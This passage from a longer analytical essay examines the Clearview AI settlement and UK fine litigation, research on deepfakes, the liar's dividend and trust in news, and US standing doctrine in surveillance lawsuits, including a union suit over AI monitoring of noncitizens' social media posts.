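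Two members of the nationwide class appealed. The advocacy group Public Citizen, whose lawyers represented them, argued that the deal made people endorse the activity they had sued over. Class members' payment would grow with Clearview's business, and the deal did not require the company to stop that activity. According to Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025), a bipartisan coalition of states wanted a court order against the company's use of the data, or at least a way for people nationwide to opt out.

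The objection that the settlement turns victims into shareholders is probably stronger in principle than in practice, since hardly anyone will want Clearview to succeed for the sake of 7 cents. A more practical worry is that class members would give up other legal claims arising from the same facts in return for a payment that might never come.

The appeals court rejected most of these objections. Hamilton wrote that the nationwide class had only a speculative claim, because Clearview had taken photographs that were already public. Winning a court order would almost certainly have required a trial, which might have used up the company's money before it paid anyone. But the court threw out the approval of the settlement on 13 July 2026, because nobody had bargained on behalf of people who were only in the nationwide class. Every representative who approved the deal belonged to one of the favoured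 state groups, and the eight original representatives had all refused to agree to it. Hamilton wrote that the ratio of ten to five to one might be fair, but the court could not tell. About three-quarters of Americans live outside the four favoured states, so the people with the weakest individual claims were also by far the largest group.

### Whether collecting faces counts as monitoring

Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) did not have to show what anyone had lost in order to penalise Clearview. According to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025), it fined the company £7.5 million in May 2022 for scraping images of UK residents. It also issued an enforcement notice, which Ashfords' *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR* describes as an order to stop using the residents' data and delete it. The fine was about 11 pence per resident,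 and the money would go to the government.

The dispute since then has been about whether British law applies to the company. Data protection law covers a foreign firm if its use of data relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK. In 2023 a tribunal found that the ICO lacked jurisdiction. The Upper Tribunal took a broader view in *ICO v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025), under which "behavioural monitoring" can include automatically collecting, sorting and storing data so that someone else may later build a profile from it, even if no human is watching. On this reading, the law applies from the moment Clearview collects a person's picture, even if nobody ever searches for her.

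Clearview also argued that its work for foreign governments put it outside the law. DLA Piper's *ICO v Clearview* (2025) reports that the tribunal held that a private company selling a service to a state does not share the state's immunity. The tribunal did not decide whether Clearview had broken the rules. That question goes back to the lower tribunal, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft.

Clearview appealed, and the Court of Appeal scheduled the case for 19 to 21 October 2026. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026), relying on an account by Privacy International, a charity that supports the regulator, reports that the court must decide whether Clearview itself monitors behaviour, whether its work relates to monitoring by its customers, and whether serving foreign states exempts it. The charity argues that if Clearview itself monitors behaviour,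 it loses regardless of the other two issues. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports that Clearview denies monitoring behaviour and says an order to delete data could end its business. The court had not ruled by the end of October.

### The case for the database

Clearview's supporters can point to particular people it has helped. The trial judge in the Illinois case acknowledged that the database had helped to solve crimes and clear people wrongly accused. Kimery (2026), in *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement*, reports that the US Bureau of Indian Affairs sought six accounts for missing-person investigations. In 2022 The New York Times described a Florida man who was charged with killing a friend in a car crash but insisted that he had been the passenger. A passer-by had pulled him from the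 wreck and left. The man's lawyer used Clearview to identify the passer-by from a police officer's body-camera footage, and prosecutors dropped the charge. The search worked because the passer-by, who had no reason to expect anyone to look for him, was in the database.

The benefits are as poorly measured as the harms. A few striking cases cannot show how many crimes the police would have failed to solve without Clearview, or how often the software led them to the wrong person. This is odd, because institutions are good at counting things like solved cases and found children. A police force could publish how many searches it ran, how many produced leads, and how many of those leads were false.

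Supporters also argue that a person who puts a photograph on a public page has no reason to expect anonymity. This is persuasive for someone who posts a portrait under their own name, but less so for people who appear in the background of other people's pictures or whose employer put them on a staff page. Someone who posts a holiday photograph knows that strangers may see it, but until recently had little reason to think that a stranger with another photograph of them could match the two and identify them. If the test is what people expect, the argument will get stronger each year because more people will have heard of face search, which is the drift that critics of privacy nicks describe.

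Hamilton left these questions to legislatures, noting that the objectors had not identified any statute that Clearview's current practices clearly violate. In states that have passed biometric privacy laws, the company has either offered residents a way to opt out or stopped doing business. Clearview can find a person's images only by searching for their face, so anyone who wants to leave the database must first give the company a photograph.

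## Deepfakes and trust in news and recordings

Clearview could help the Florida driver only because everyone accepted the police officer's body-camera footage as real. A deepfake is a recording made or altered with AI so that a person seems to do or say something they never did. As deepfakes improve, viewers can believe a fake recording or disbelieve a real one.

When people believe a fake, someone is usually harmed. In January 2024, according to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), fraudsters used AI-generated participants in a video conference to take $25 million from the engineering firm Arup. In October 2026, a video seemed to show Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, falling on his face on arrival in Fiji. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Australian PM Collapsing, Falling Face First Into The Ground* (2026) reports that a detection tool rated it 98.8 percent likely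 to be AI-made. Exposing a fake may not undo the damage. PsyPost describes an experiment in which fact-checks made people less likely to believe fake videos of politicians but did not repair the politicians' reputations, although most of the ill feeling toward them faded within a week.

When people disbelieve a true recording, there may be no identifiable victim. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof*, a 2026 article on the International Criminal Court, describes a hypothetical state that dismisses footage of its soldiers mistreating detainees as fabricated. An acquittal would harm the detainees, but if the judges convict and the public still becomes a little slower to believe the next such video, the harm is diffuse.

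### The liar's dividend

The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this problem the liar's dividend. Once people know that convincing deepfakes exist, someone faced with authentic evidence can benefit by calling it fake. The excuse relies on public awareness of deepfakes, so the liar doesn't have to make one, and every news story or warning about them makes the excuse a little more believable. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* points out that the claim can also help a defendant whom the judges don't believe, presumably because the prosecution must spend time proving that the recording is real.

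In September 2025, a circulating video showed someone throwing items from an upstairs White House window. The press office told several news outlets that it showed a contractor doing routine maintenance. Hours later, Price (2025) reported in *Trump says video showing items thrown from White House is AI* that President Trump had called the video AI-generated. In the Durango Herald version of the story, Trump also said the windows were sealed and weighed about 600 pounds each, then remarked, "If something happens that's really bad, maybe I'll have to just blame AI."

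President Trump dismissed a recording that his own staff had apparently confirmed. But he may have believed what he said, and he had little to gain from denying that a contractor had thrown something out of a window.

Other cases matter more but are harder to check. After riots in France on 17 October 2026, President Macron accused foreign politicians of spreading AI-generated images of the unrest. *Macron’s AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that he did not say which images he meant. Some may well have been fake, but nobody can test a claim about unnamed images, and such a claim casts doubt on the genuine ones too.

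The excuse that a recording is fake is also older than convincing deepfakes. In 2017 Jim Fouts, an American mayor, called recordings of his insulting remarks about women and Black people "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed that the recordings were authentic.

### Experiments on doubt and denial

Vaccari and Chadwick (2020) showed 2,005 British adults a deepfake of Barack Obama insulting Donald Trump. One group saw a deceptive 4-second clip, another saw a deceptive 26-second clip, and a third saw the full video, which reveals that the comedian Jordan Peele is doing the voice. The researchers then asked whether Obama had ever called Trump a "dipshit". About 15 percent of the 4-second group, 16 percent of the 26-second group and 17 percent of the full-video group said yes, so the deceptive clips fooled no more people than the full video did. However, they left more people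 unsure. Between 35 and 37 percent of those who saw a deceptive clip answered that they didn't know, compared with 27.5 percent of those who saw the full video.

Vaccari and Chadwick concluded that deepfakes reduce trust in news on social media by making people uncertain. In their model, the deceptive clips raised the share of uncertain people by 8.5 percentage points, and uncertain people scored 0.175 points lower on a four-point trust scale. Multiplying the two gives a fall in trust of 0.015 points. The clips also directly raised trust by 0.005 points in the model, so the total fall is about 0.01 points, which a study of this size cannot distinguish from zero. The experiment is good evidence that a deepfake can confuse people, but very weak evidence that it lowers their trust in news.

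*Seeing Is Not Believing* (Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues, 2026) compared 100 participants in two groups, one that first watched AI-generated videos and one that first watched human-made ones. Both groups then watched human-made videos. Those who had started with AI videos reported more doubt about whether the later ones were authentic, even though the researchers had clearly labelled the AI videos. Labels are a popular remedy for deepfakes, and this result suggests they may prevent deception without preventing doubt. But the study was small, and participants reported their doubt in the same session, so it may not last.

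Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether politicians benefit from calling true stories about themselves fake. They ran five experiments with 15,287 Americans between February 2021 and November 2022, using four real scandals in which a former politician had said something offensive. Participants read a transcript, though in two of the experiments some watched the video instead. In most of the experiments, the politician then either stayed silent or issued a statement, written by the researchers, calling the story false. One version of the statement stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and another blamed political opponents.

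After a written report, both statements raised support for the politician, the first by 0.17 standard deviations and the second by 0.21, which researchers in this field consider a medium-sized effect. In the first experiment, 44 percent of people opposed a politician who stayed silent, but only 32 to 34 percent opposed one who said the report was fake. Even people from the other party became less opposed.

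The same lie mostly failed after a video. Three of the four comparisons showed no gain, and the fourth, from November 2022, showed a rise of 0.14 standard deviations when the politician blamed opponents. By then more people had heard of deepfakes, but an election had also just taken place and the participants came from a different survey company. The wording may explain part of the gap between text and video, since the politician claimed that someone had made a deepfake in the video case but only denied the story in the text case. The experiments also predate public access to generators such as OpenAI's Sora 2 and Google's Veo 3, so video evidence may be less effective against such lies now.

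It is also unclear how much of the liar's dividend depends on fakes. Schiff and colleagues found that politicians did better by calling a story misinformation than by apologizing, but they describe this only as at least as effective as a simple denial. If "I never said that" works about as well as "that recording is fake", most of the benefit comes from lying and little from AI. The false claims also did not reduce general trust in the media, though at most a third of people in the comparison groups trusted the media to begin with.

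### A quiz for newspaper readers

Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, studied what people do after they learn how convincing AI fakes are. In February and March 2025, 17,199 readers of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a respected Munich newspaper, took one of two quizzes. One showed three pairs of pictures and asked which ones AI had generated, while the other asked which countries pictures came from. Readers got 88 percent of the geography questions right but only 28 percent of the AI questions, which was barely better than guessing among the four possible answers.

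The AI quiz raised concern about misinformation by 0.3 standard deviations. It also lowered trust in news, including in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. The drop was 0.05 standard deviations in the researchers' July 2026 slides and 0.1 in the abstract of their working paper. Yet over the next three days, readers who took the AI quiz visited the newspaper's website 2.5 percent more than the others, or about one extra visit every nine days. After five months, about 3 percent of them had cancelled their subscriptions, compared with about 4 percent of the others. That is a difference of roughly 37 people among the 6,158 whose subscriptions the researchers could follow.

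Campante and colleagues' explanation is that readers compare sources. Suppose, with invented figures, that a newspaper gets 2 stories in 100 wrong and a social media feed gets 10 wrong. AI fakes then add 10 errors to the feed but only 1 to the newspaper, whose staff check pictures before printing them. The newspaper now has 3 errors in 100 and the feed has 20, so the newspaper's advantage has grown from 8 errors to 17. A sensible reader would use the newspaper more, even while trusting it slightly less.

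However, 94 percent of the quiz-takers already subscribed. Heavy readers accounted for the extra visits, while light readers didn't change their habits. People who trust no newspaper might react to the same quiz by giving up on news, and this experiment can't rule that out. The worry also seems to have worn off, since a survey of 1,683 other people in February 2026 found no lasting rise in concern.

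### Why falling trust is hard to blame on AI

Trust in news has fallen. According to Gallup's *Trust in Media at New Low of 28% in U.S.*, between 68 and 72 percent of Americans trusted the mass media in the 1970s, compared with 53 percent in 1997, 40 percent in 2020 and 28 percent in 2025. Trust fell 40 points from 1972 to 2025, and 28 of those points were lost by 2020, before most people had heard of an AI image generator. The decline has since sped up to more than two points a year, which is consistent with AI making things worse but also with the effects of a pandemic and two bitter elections. Axios' *Media trust hits new low across the political spectrum* (2025) attributes a historic gap between the parties to Trump's election in 2016. In 2025, trust stood at 51 percent among Democrats and 8 percent among Republicans.

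The Reuters Institute (2026) surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets and found that 37 percent trusted the news, the lowest share since the series began in 2015 (University of Oxford, *Trust in news is at a ten-year low*). Trust had fallen in 29 of the markets. The survey also found that social media and video networks had overtaken television and news organisations' own websites as the most widely used way to get news. GIJN's *‘Unsettled Time’* predicts that trust will fall further as this shift continues.

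When people get more of their news from sources they trust less, average trust can fall without anyone changing their mind about any source. Suppose a woman trusts 60 percent of the news she reads in a newspaper and 20 percent of the news she sees on social media. If she gets half her news from each, she trusts 40 percent of it. If she later gets three-quarters from social media, she trusts 30 percent.

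The Philippines, which had one of the sharpest falls in 2026, fits this explanation fairly well. VERA Files, a Philippine fact-checking organisation, reports that trust in news overall fell to 28 percent, while trust in most individual news brands barely changed, staying between the high 50s and mid-60s. The share of people concerned about what is real online was 66 percent, almost the same as the year before. If fakes had caused the fall, one might have expected more people to worry about them.

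These surveys have a more basic problem as evidence about deepfakes. Gallup asks whether the media report the news fully, accurately and fairly, and someone who thinks journalists are biased can say no and still believe every video they see. AI fakes also improved gradually rather than arriving on a single date, as the Snowden disclosures did, so there is no clear before and after to compare. Nearly everyone heard about them, so there is no obvious comparison group either.

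People may reject a recording for reasons that have little to do with AI. In March 2024 an Israeli news presenter posted a recording in which General al-Burhan, Sudan's military leader, seemed to order soldiers to occupy civilians' homes. Investigators found that it was AI-generated. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) reports that most commenters distrusted the post, but only 10.3 percent of comments mentioned AI. People mainly judged the recording by who had posted it and whether it matched their politics, which would have led them to reject a genuine recording too.

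### The sceptics' case

Some researchers think alarm about deepfakes does more harm than the deepfakes themselves. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in 2023 that AI was unlikely to greatly increase the quantity, quality or personalization of disinformation. Other work suggests that people come across misinformation less often than commonly assumed. If most of what people see is true, a warning that makes them doubt everything will mostly reduce their trust in accurate information.

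Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Doubt*, tested a warning about AI disinformation on 897 Canadians. Some watched a two-minute video about how people can use AI to create political disinformation, others watched one about AI art, and a third group watched nothing. Everyone then judged eight news items, half of them true. The odds of calling an item fake were 1.16 times as high among people who saw the disinformation video as among those who watched nothing, which is roughly the difference between rejecting 56 and 52 percent of items. The effect was as large for true items as for false ones, and people got no better at telling them apart.

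This weakly supports the sceptics. The 1.16 figure comes from an analysis that treats each person's eight judgements as independent, which tends to make a result look more certain than it is. When Tulin and colleagues instead gave each person a single score for their tendency to call things fake, the groups did not differ significantly.

Sceptics also argue that more doubt can be good, for example when a person who used to believe every video starts checking who posted it. Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, found that people who were overconfident in their judgements were more willing to share videos, so some viewers could benefit from more doubt.

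Even fully justified doubt about recordings can be a loss. Suppose that 100 corrupt officials are caught taking bribes on video, while other people fake bribery videos of 99 honest officials. About half of all such videos are then genuine. If faking becomes ten times as common, there are 990 fakes to the same 100 genuine videos, and only about 9 percent are genuine. A careful viewer should now doubt a bribery video unless there is other evidence. This doubt protects viewers from deception, but recordings are still worse evidence than they were when fakes were rare, and a citizen who films a real bribe finds it harder to prove.

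### Telling healthy doubt from blanket distrust

The EU requires the largest platforms to assess their effects on civic discourse, and an assessor who asked only whether people had become more suspicious would not learn whether the suspicion was doing any good. Psychologists separate the two with signal detection theory. Let H be the share of fake recordings that people call fake, F the share of true recordings that they call fake, and z the function that converts a share into its position on a normal curve. Then:

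discrimination = z(H) − z(F)

bias = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Discrimination measures how well people tell real recordings from fake ones, and it is zero when they call both fake equally often. Bias is positive when people lean towards "real", negative when they lean towards "fake", and zero when they lean neither way. Healthy doubt raises discrimination, while blanket distrust lowers bias without changing discrimination.

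Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, had 87 people judge 18 real clips and 18 clips made with Veo 3 and two other generators. Participants recognized 64 percent of the real clips and, averaged over the three generators, 57 percent of the AI clips. So H is 0.57 and F is 0.36, which gives a discrimination of about 0.53 and a bias of about +0.09, a slight lean towards "real". The researchers, however, concluded from the low score on real clips that people tend to assume videos are AI-made. Xue and colleagues found much the same lean towards "real" with 973 Americans and videos from Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney, with an accuracy of 62.5 percent, a discrimination of 0.66 and a bias of 0.02. Neither study shows blanket distrust of video, though both used fairly harmless scenes, and people may react differently to a video of a politician they dislike.

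An assessor would also need to know how common fakes are. Suppose viewers with the accuracy of those 87 people see 10,000 recordings, of which 100 are fake. They catch 57 of the fakes and wrongly reject 3,564 true recordings. Now suppose a warning makes them more suspicious but no more discerning, so that they reject 46 percent of true recordings instead of 36. They catch about 67 fakes but reject 4,554 true recordings. Each extra fake caught costs them 99 true recordings, so the warning is worth giving only if believing a fake does at least 99 times as much harm as rejecting a true recording. (People scrolling through a feed probably reject far fewer videos than people in an experiment who know that some are fake.)

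Doubt should also be greater for less reliable sources. Campante and colleagues asked people to rate six sources from 0 to 3, and their figures allow a rough check of this.

| Source | Average trust | Change after the AI quiz | Change as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Süddeutsche Zeitung* | 2.90 | −0.019 | −0.7% |
| ARD and ZDF (public broadcasters) | 2.79 | −0.023 | −0.8% |
| *Bild* (a tabloid) | 0.79 | −0.049 | −6% |
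| Instagram | 0.74 | −0.047 | −6% |
| TikTok | 0.25 | −0.020 | −8% |
| X | 0.24 | −0.031 | −13% |

Sources that readers already distrusted lost proportionally far more trust. This looks more like healthy doubt than blanket distrust, provided that readers were right about which sources deserved more trust. Blanket distrust would have hurt the newspaper and the public broadcasters about as much as TikTok.

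A company could not use any of these measurements to work out how much of the doubt its own product had caused. A firm that makes one of several video generators is like one of Parfit's thousand torturers. Few companies mention this kind of harm in their filings. Some could at least estimate how many of the fakes in circulation came from their generators, as Google could with Veo 3, which watermarks its videos. But that count would leave out the liar's dividend, because a true recording that someone dismisses as fake carries no such watermark.

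## US lawsuits over surveillance

US federal courts have dismissed several of the broadest challenges to government surveillance because the plaintiffs lacked standing, without deciding whether the surveillance was lawful. People worried about government surveillance usually know which agency concerns them, whereas a voter who has stopped trusting recordings has nobody obvious to sue, because no single company caused the doubt.

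### What a plaintiff must show

The US Constitution lets federal courts decide only "Cases" and "Controversies", and the courts read those words as limiting who may sue. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the Supreme Court said that a plaintiff must show a concrete and personal injury, that the injury is "fairly traceable" to the challenged conduct, and that winning the case would relieve it.

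The man who closed the page about a banned political group could fail on all three requirements. He has lost an evening's reading, which a judge may not consider an injury. He may have been thinking of his employer or internet provider as much as the government, so the cause is unclear. An order to stop the monitoring might not bring him back to the page if he doubted the agency had obeyed it.

At the start of a case, a plaintiff usually needs only plausible allegations, but later needs evidence. Someone challenging a secret programme may therefore get past the first stage and fail later.

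### *Laird v. Tatum* and the subjective chill

After the Detroit riot of 1967, the US Army began collecting more information about civilian protest, in case the president sent troops to restore order again. Agents attended public meetings and clipped newspapers, and the Army kept some of the results in a computer data bank in Maryland. Christopher Pyle, a former Army captain, exposed the system in a magazine article in 1970. Arlo Tatum, who worked for an organisation of conscientious objectors, and other activists then sued. They argued that the surveillance discouraged people from using their First Amendment rights to speech and association.

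In 1972 the Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 against Tatum's group. Chief Justice Burger wrote that a "subjective 'chill'" could not substitute for a specific present harm or the threat of a specific future one. He accepted that the government can violate the First Amendment by deterring speech indirectly, but said that in earlier cases the government had used some power to regulate, forbid or compel. In one of those cases, the Post Office held back communist literature from abroad unless the addressee asked for it in writing. Tatum's group based its claim only on knowing that the Army was collecting information and fearing that the Army might one day misuse it.

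The plaintiffs' own lawyer weakened their case by telling the justices that his clients could not be cowed, but were speaking for millions who could. Burger replied in a footnote that, if so, the clients had no personal stake in the case. People frightened enough to have an injury are unlikely to put their names on a lawsuit against the Army, so those who do sue will struggle to show that they were frightened. Some plaintiffs can avoid this problem by suing under a pseudonym or through an organisation.

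Justice Douglas, dissenting, thought that people the Army was watching should not have to wait to sue until they lost a job or a reputation. Justice Rehnquist's deciding vote was disputed because, while working for the Justice Department, he had defended the Army's programme to a Senate subcommittee and said that Tatum's suit did not belong in court. He refused to step aside. Without him the justices would have split 4–4, leaving in place an appeals court ruling in Tatum's favour.

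### *Clapper* and the cost of being careful

In 2008 Congress let the government intercept the communications of foreigners abroad without showing probable cause that each target was a foreign agent. On the day the law took effect, a group of lawyers, journalists, unions and human rights organisations challenged it in court. They could not be targets themselves, but their work involved talking to people who probably were, such as clients whom the government had linked to terrorism. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the trial judge attributed the chilling of their speech to a "purely subjective fear of surveillance". An appeals court reversed that decision in 2011, finding an "objectively reasonable likelihood" that the government would intercept their messages.

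The Supreme Court reversed again on 26 February 2013, also by 5 votes to 4. Justice Alito wrote that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending", and that a reasonable likelihood of injury was not enough. The majority said five things would all have to happen for the plaintiffs to be injured. The government would have to target the plaintiffs' contacts, and use the 2008 law rather than some other power to do it. The secret intelligence court would have to approve, the interception would have to succeed, and the plaintiffs' own messages would have to be among those intercepted.

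Multiplying the chances of several uncertain steps produces a small number. If each of the five steps had an 80 percent chance, the chance of all five for a single contact or message would be 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. But these plaintiffs had many contacts and messages. If each of 500 messages had only a 1 percent chance of interception, the chance of at least one interception would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99 percent. (This assumes the chances for each message are independent, which was not entirely true, because a refusal by the secret court could have protected many messages at once, although that court seldom refused anything.) Justice Breyer, in dissent, thought interception was as likely as most future events that common sense tells us to expect.

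The plaintiffs also argued that they had already been harmed because they were flying abroad for conversations they no longer dared to have by phone. Alito answered that they "cannot manufacture standing" by spending money out of fear of a hypothetical harm. Otherwise, anyone could gain standing by buying a plane ticket. That objection is fair when the fear is fanciful, but the rule also excludes spending on sensible precautions. A journalist who thinks there is a one in twenty chance that a phone call will send a source to prison should probably take the flight, even though the prison term is not certainly impending. The majority softened the rule in a footnote acknowledging that the Court had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" instead, and plaintiffs have relied on that phrase ever since.

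The Snowden disclosures began a little over three months later and supplied some of the missing evidence. In 2015 an appeals court let the American Civil Liberties Union challenge the collection of phone records, because a leaked order showed that its phone company had been handing them over. In 2017 another appeals court accepted the argument of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, that it took part in more than a trillion international communications a year, so the NSA was almost bound to copy some of them. But that court dismissed the case in 2021 because the government could not defend itself without revealing state secrets.

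### One class of consumers, divided in two

*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a case about a company's records, matters for any large database. In 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car, and the dealer refused to sell it because a credit report listed his name as a match for one on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. TransUnion, the credit reporting company, had compared only first and last names. A jury found TransUnion had broken federal law in its treatment of 8,185 people whose files carried such an alert, and awarded each of them about $7,300, or $60 million in all. An appeals court reduced the total to about $40 million.

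The Supreme Court divided the class. The 1,853 members whose reports TransUnion had sent to businesses had standing to sue over the inaccurate files. The other 6,332 did not, because the parties had no record of any report about them going out during the seven months the parties examined. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for a majority of five, compared the false alerts to an insulting letter that someone writes and leaves in a desk drawer. The comparison somewhat favors TransUnion, which kept its files in order to sell reports from them.

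The majority accepted that a person at serious risk of future harm may ask a court for an order to prevent it, but held that she cannot get damages for the risk alone. This rejects, at least for damages, Shrader-Frechette's suggestion that raising someone's risk is a way of harming them. The woman in the square whom nobody has looked up is in much the same position as the 6,332. Together, the two rulings make it hard to sue whether or not a person knows about the surveillance. A court may find that her fear does not count even if she changed her plans, as in *Clapper*, or that nothing happened to her if she never knew, as in *TransUnion*. Kavanaugh did leave open whether distress at learning of a risk could be an injury.

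Justice Thomas wrote the main dissent, which the Court's three liberals joined. He argued that Congress had given each consumer a right to a carefully prepared file, and that people had traditionally been able to sue over the violation of a private right alone. He also pointed out that the ruling might only move such claims to state courts, which Article III of the Constitution does not bind.

### A subpoena for donors' names

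The most important recent case for chilling effects involved First Choice Women's Resource Centers, a chain of anti-abortion pregnancy centres in New Jersey. In 2023 the state's attorney general subpoenaed the chain for information about its donors. According to Religion Clause's *Supreme Court* (2026), he wanted their names, addresses, phone numbers and employers so that officials could ask a sample of donors whether they had wrongly believed that the centres provided abortions. New Jersey said the subpoena had not chilled anyone's right to associate.

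On 29 April 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026) explains that the organisation had shown a "present injury" to its right of association. According to *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* by Greenfield, Henthorne and colleagues (2026), the Court reasoned that merely issuing the subpoena would deter donors, so it did not matter that no court had yet enforced it. Justice Gorsuch's opinion compared the subpoena to Alabama's attempt in the 1950s to obtain the membership lists of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation. Mother Jones' *Supreme Court Just Made It Harder to Investigate Anti-Abortion Crisis Pregnancy Centers* (2026) quotes Gorsuch saying that such demands chill association even when only government officials would see the names.

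The Court did not decide whether the subpoena was lawful, but it treated deterrence very differently than it had in *Laird*. First Choice did not have to point to a donor whom the state had punished. According to a passage quoted in Alliance Defending Freedom's *9-0 US Supreme Court*, a press release from the winning side, an official demand is "enough to discourage reasonable individuals from associating with a group". The Court inferred how unnamed third parties would probably behave. Each donor may have lost little, and many may not have noticed the subpoena at all, but the organisation could present their combined reaction as a serious injury of its own.

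It is less clear how much *First Choice* helps people who object to mass monitoring. The subpoena named First Choice, so the organization knew that the state wanted its records, and none of the five uncertainties in *Clapper* arose. A subpoena also uses compulsory power, which Burger had already distinguished from mere watching. The donors' names were private, whereas software that scans social media mostly reads what people have published. The safest reading is that *First Choice* makes it easier to prove that a known government act deters people, but not to prove that a secret act took place.

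If that is right, the law of standing gives officials a strange incentive to choose broad, quiet surveillance over targeted demands. An attorney general who demands one charity's donor list can expect to be in federal court before seeing any names, while an agency that quietly scans the posts of everyone who follows the charity may never have to defend itself, even if it deters more people.

### AI monitoring of noncitizens' posts

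In *UAW v. State Department*, filed in New York in October 2025, the United Automobile Workers (UAW), the Communications Workers of America and the American Federation of Teachers sued the Departments of State and Homeland Security. The *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026), filed by the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the unions' other lawyers, alleges that the government uses AI and other automated tools to search the posts of noncitizens who are lawfully in the country for opinions it dislikes. The unions say that officials then threaten people who express those opinions with immigration penalties to silence others.

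Unlike the wiretapping in *Clapper*, much of this happened in public. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Unions challenge alleged government surveillance program targeting noncitizens* lists the main steps. In March 2025 the State Department launched "Catch and Revoke" to cancel the visas of students it considered supporters of Hamas. In April the immigration enforcement agency ICE gave the software company Palantir $30 million to build a surveillance platform. In September the State Department told consular officers to take "appropriate action" over noncitizens' remarks about the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk.

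The unions surveyed their members to show the programme's effect. beSpacific's *Labor Unions, EFF Sue Trump Administration to Stop Ideological Surveillance* reports that, among respondents who knew about the programme, more than 60 percent of UAW members and more than 30 percent of CWA members said it had changed what they did on social media. Among noncitizens, the figures were over 80 and over 40 percent. As with PEN's survey of writers, those who replied may not be typical, and the gap between the two unions suggests that the answers depend heavily on who belongs to each. But a court can find standing without an accurate percentage, since one injured member can be enough. EFF also reports that members avoided rallies, and that one did not report a wage theft claim because they feared the programme. That person may have lost money, which a judge can recognise as an injury much more easily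 than an unwritten post.

An organisation has associational standing if at least one of its members could sue, the case fits its purpose, and the members do not need to take part individually. It has organisational standing if it has suffered an injury of its own. The unions claimed both, and said their own injury was that frightened members were harder to recruit, organise and represent. Extra work alone would not be enough, because the Supreme Court held in 2024 that a group cannot "spend its way into standing" by campaigning against a policy it dislikes.

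In the government's main brief, *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, Clayton and Jude (2026) challenged both the unions' standing and the court's power to hear the case. In a later reply, the U.S. government (2026) argued that the unions had shown no continuing injury and no sufficient risk of a future one, and that an order against the programme would interfere with immigration enforcement in ways that three provisions of immigration law forbid. The standing argument has obvious support in the older cases. A member who deletes a post because officials might read it looks much like Tatum, and someone who predicts that officials will find the post, object to it and act on it relies on a chain of events, as the *Clapper* plaintiffs did.

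In April, the unions responded in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (Hasan, Poirot and colleagues, 2026). A week later the Supreme Court decided *First Choice*, and the unions quickly told the judge that the decision supported their standing, according to Law360's *International Union, United Automobile, Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America* (2026).

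Judge Alvin Hellerstein refused to dismiss the case on 1 October 2026. The order's docket entry, reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *International Union, United Automobile, Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America*, records that the unions have "organizational and associational standing" and that the court has jurisdiction. In the central reasoning, quoted in EFF's *A Victory for Freedom of Speech Online* (2026), Hellerstein found that the threat of immigration penalties was enough to deter "a person of ordinary firmness" from speaking. He found it "objectively reasonable" for noncitizens to keep disfavoured opinions to themselves, given a "credible threat" that the government would act against them.

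This test avoids *Laird* because it depends on how an ordinary person would react, and so more on the threat than on the plaintiff's own fears. It also fits Burger's exception, because the government has the power to deport the people it is watching. The phrase "objectively reasonable" may be its weak point. *Clapper* rejected an "objectively reasonable likelihood" of interception as too low a standard, and the government can argue on appeal that Hellerstein has revived it. The unions' best answer is probably that the two phrases apply to different questions. In *Clapper* it was uncertain whether the government would ever intercept the plaintiffs' messages, whereas here the harm is self-censorship, which has already begun. The unions can add that people facing a credible threat of enforcement can generally challenge a law before being prosecuted under it.

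The order came early in the case, so the unions still have to prove that the programme works as they describe, and the government can still argue that it is lawful. The reasoning also does not obviously extend to citizens, whom officials cannot deport for a post. The unions make one claim on behalf of everyone else, which is that members have a right to hear what noncitizens would have said. If the court accepts that claim, it will come closer to recognising a diffuse harm than it would by accepting the others, because readers seldom know what people decided not to post.

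Other plaintiffs are making similar arguments. The Stanford Daily's *Judge denies government motion to dismiss Stanford Daily lawsuit* describes a suit by that student newspaper, which said that international students had stopped writing for it or commenting on political subjects. Two noncitizen students joined the suit as Jane and John Doe, and such pseudonyms are one way to include plaintiffs who are afraid to sue under their own names. The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) persuaded a trial court that a related policy violated the First Amendment, but in August 2026 it was still defending its standing on appeal (AAUP 2026).

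### The documentary makers' suit

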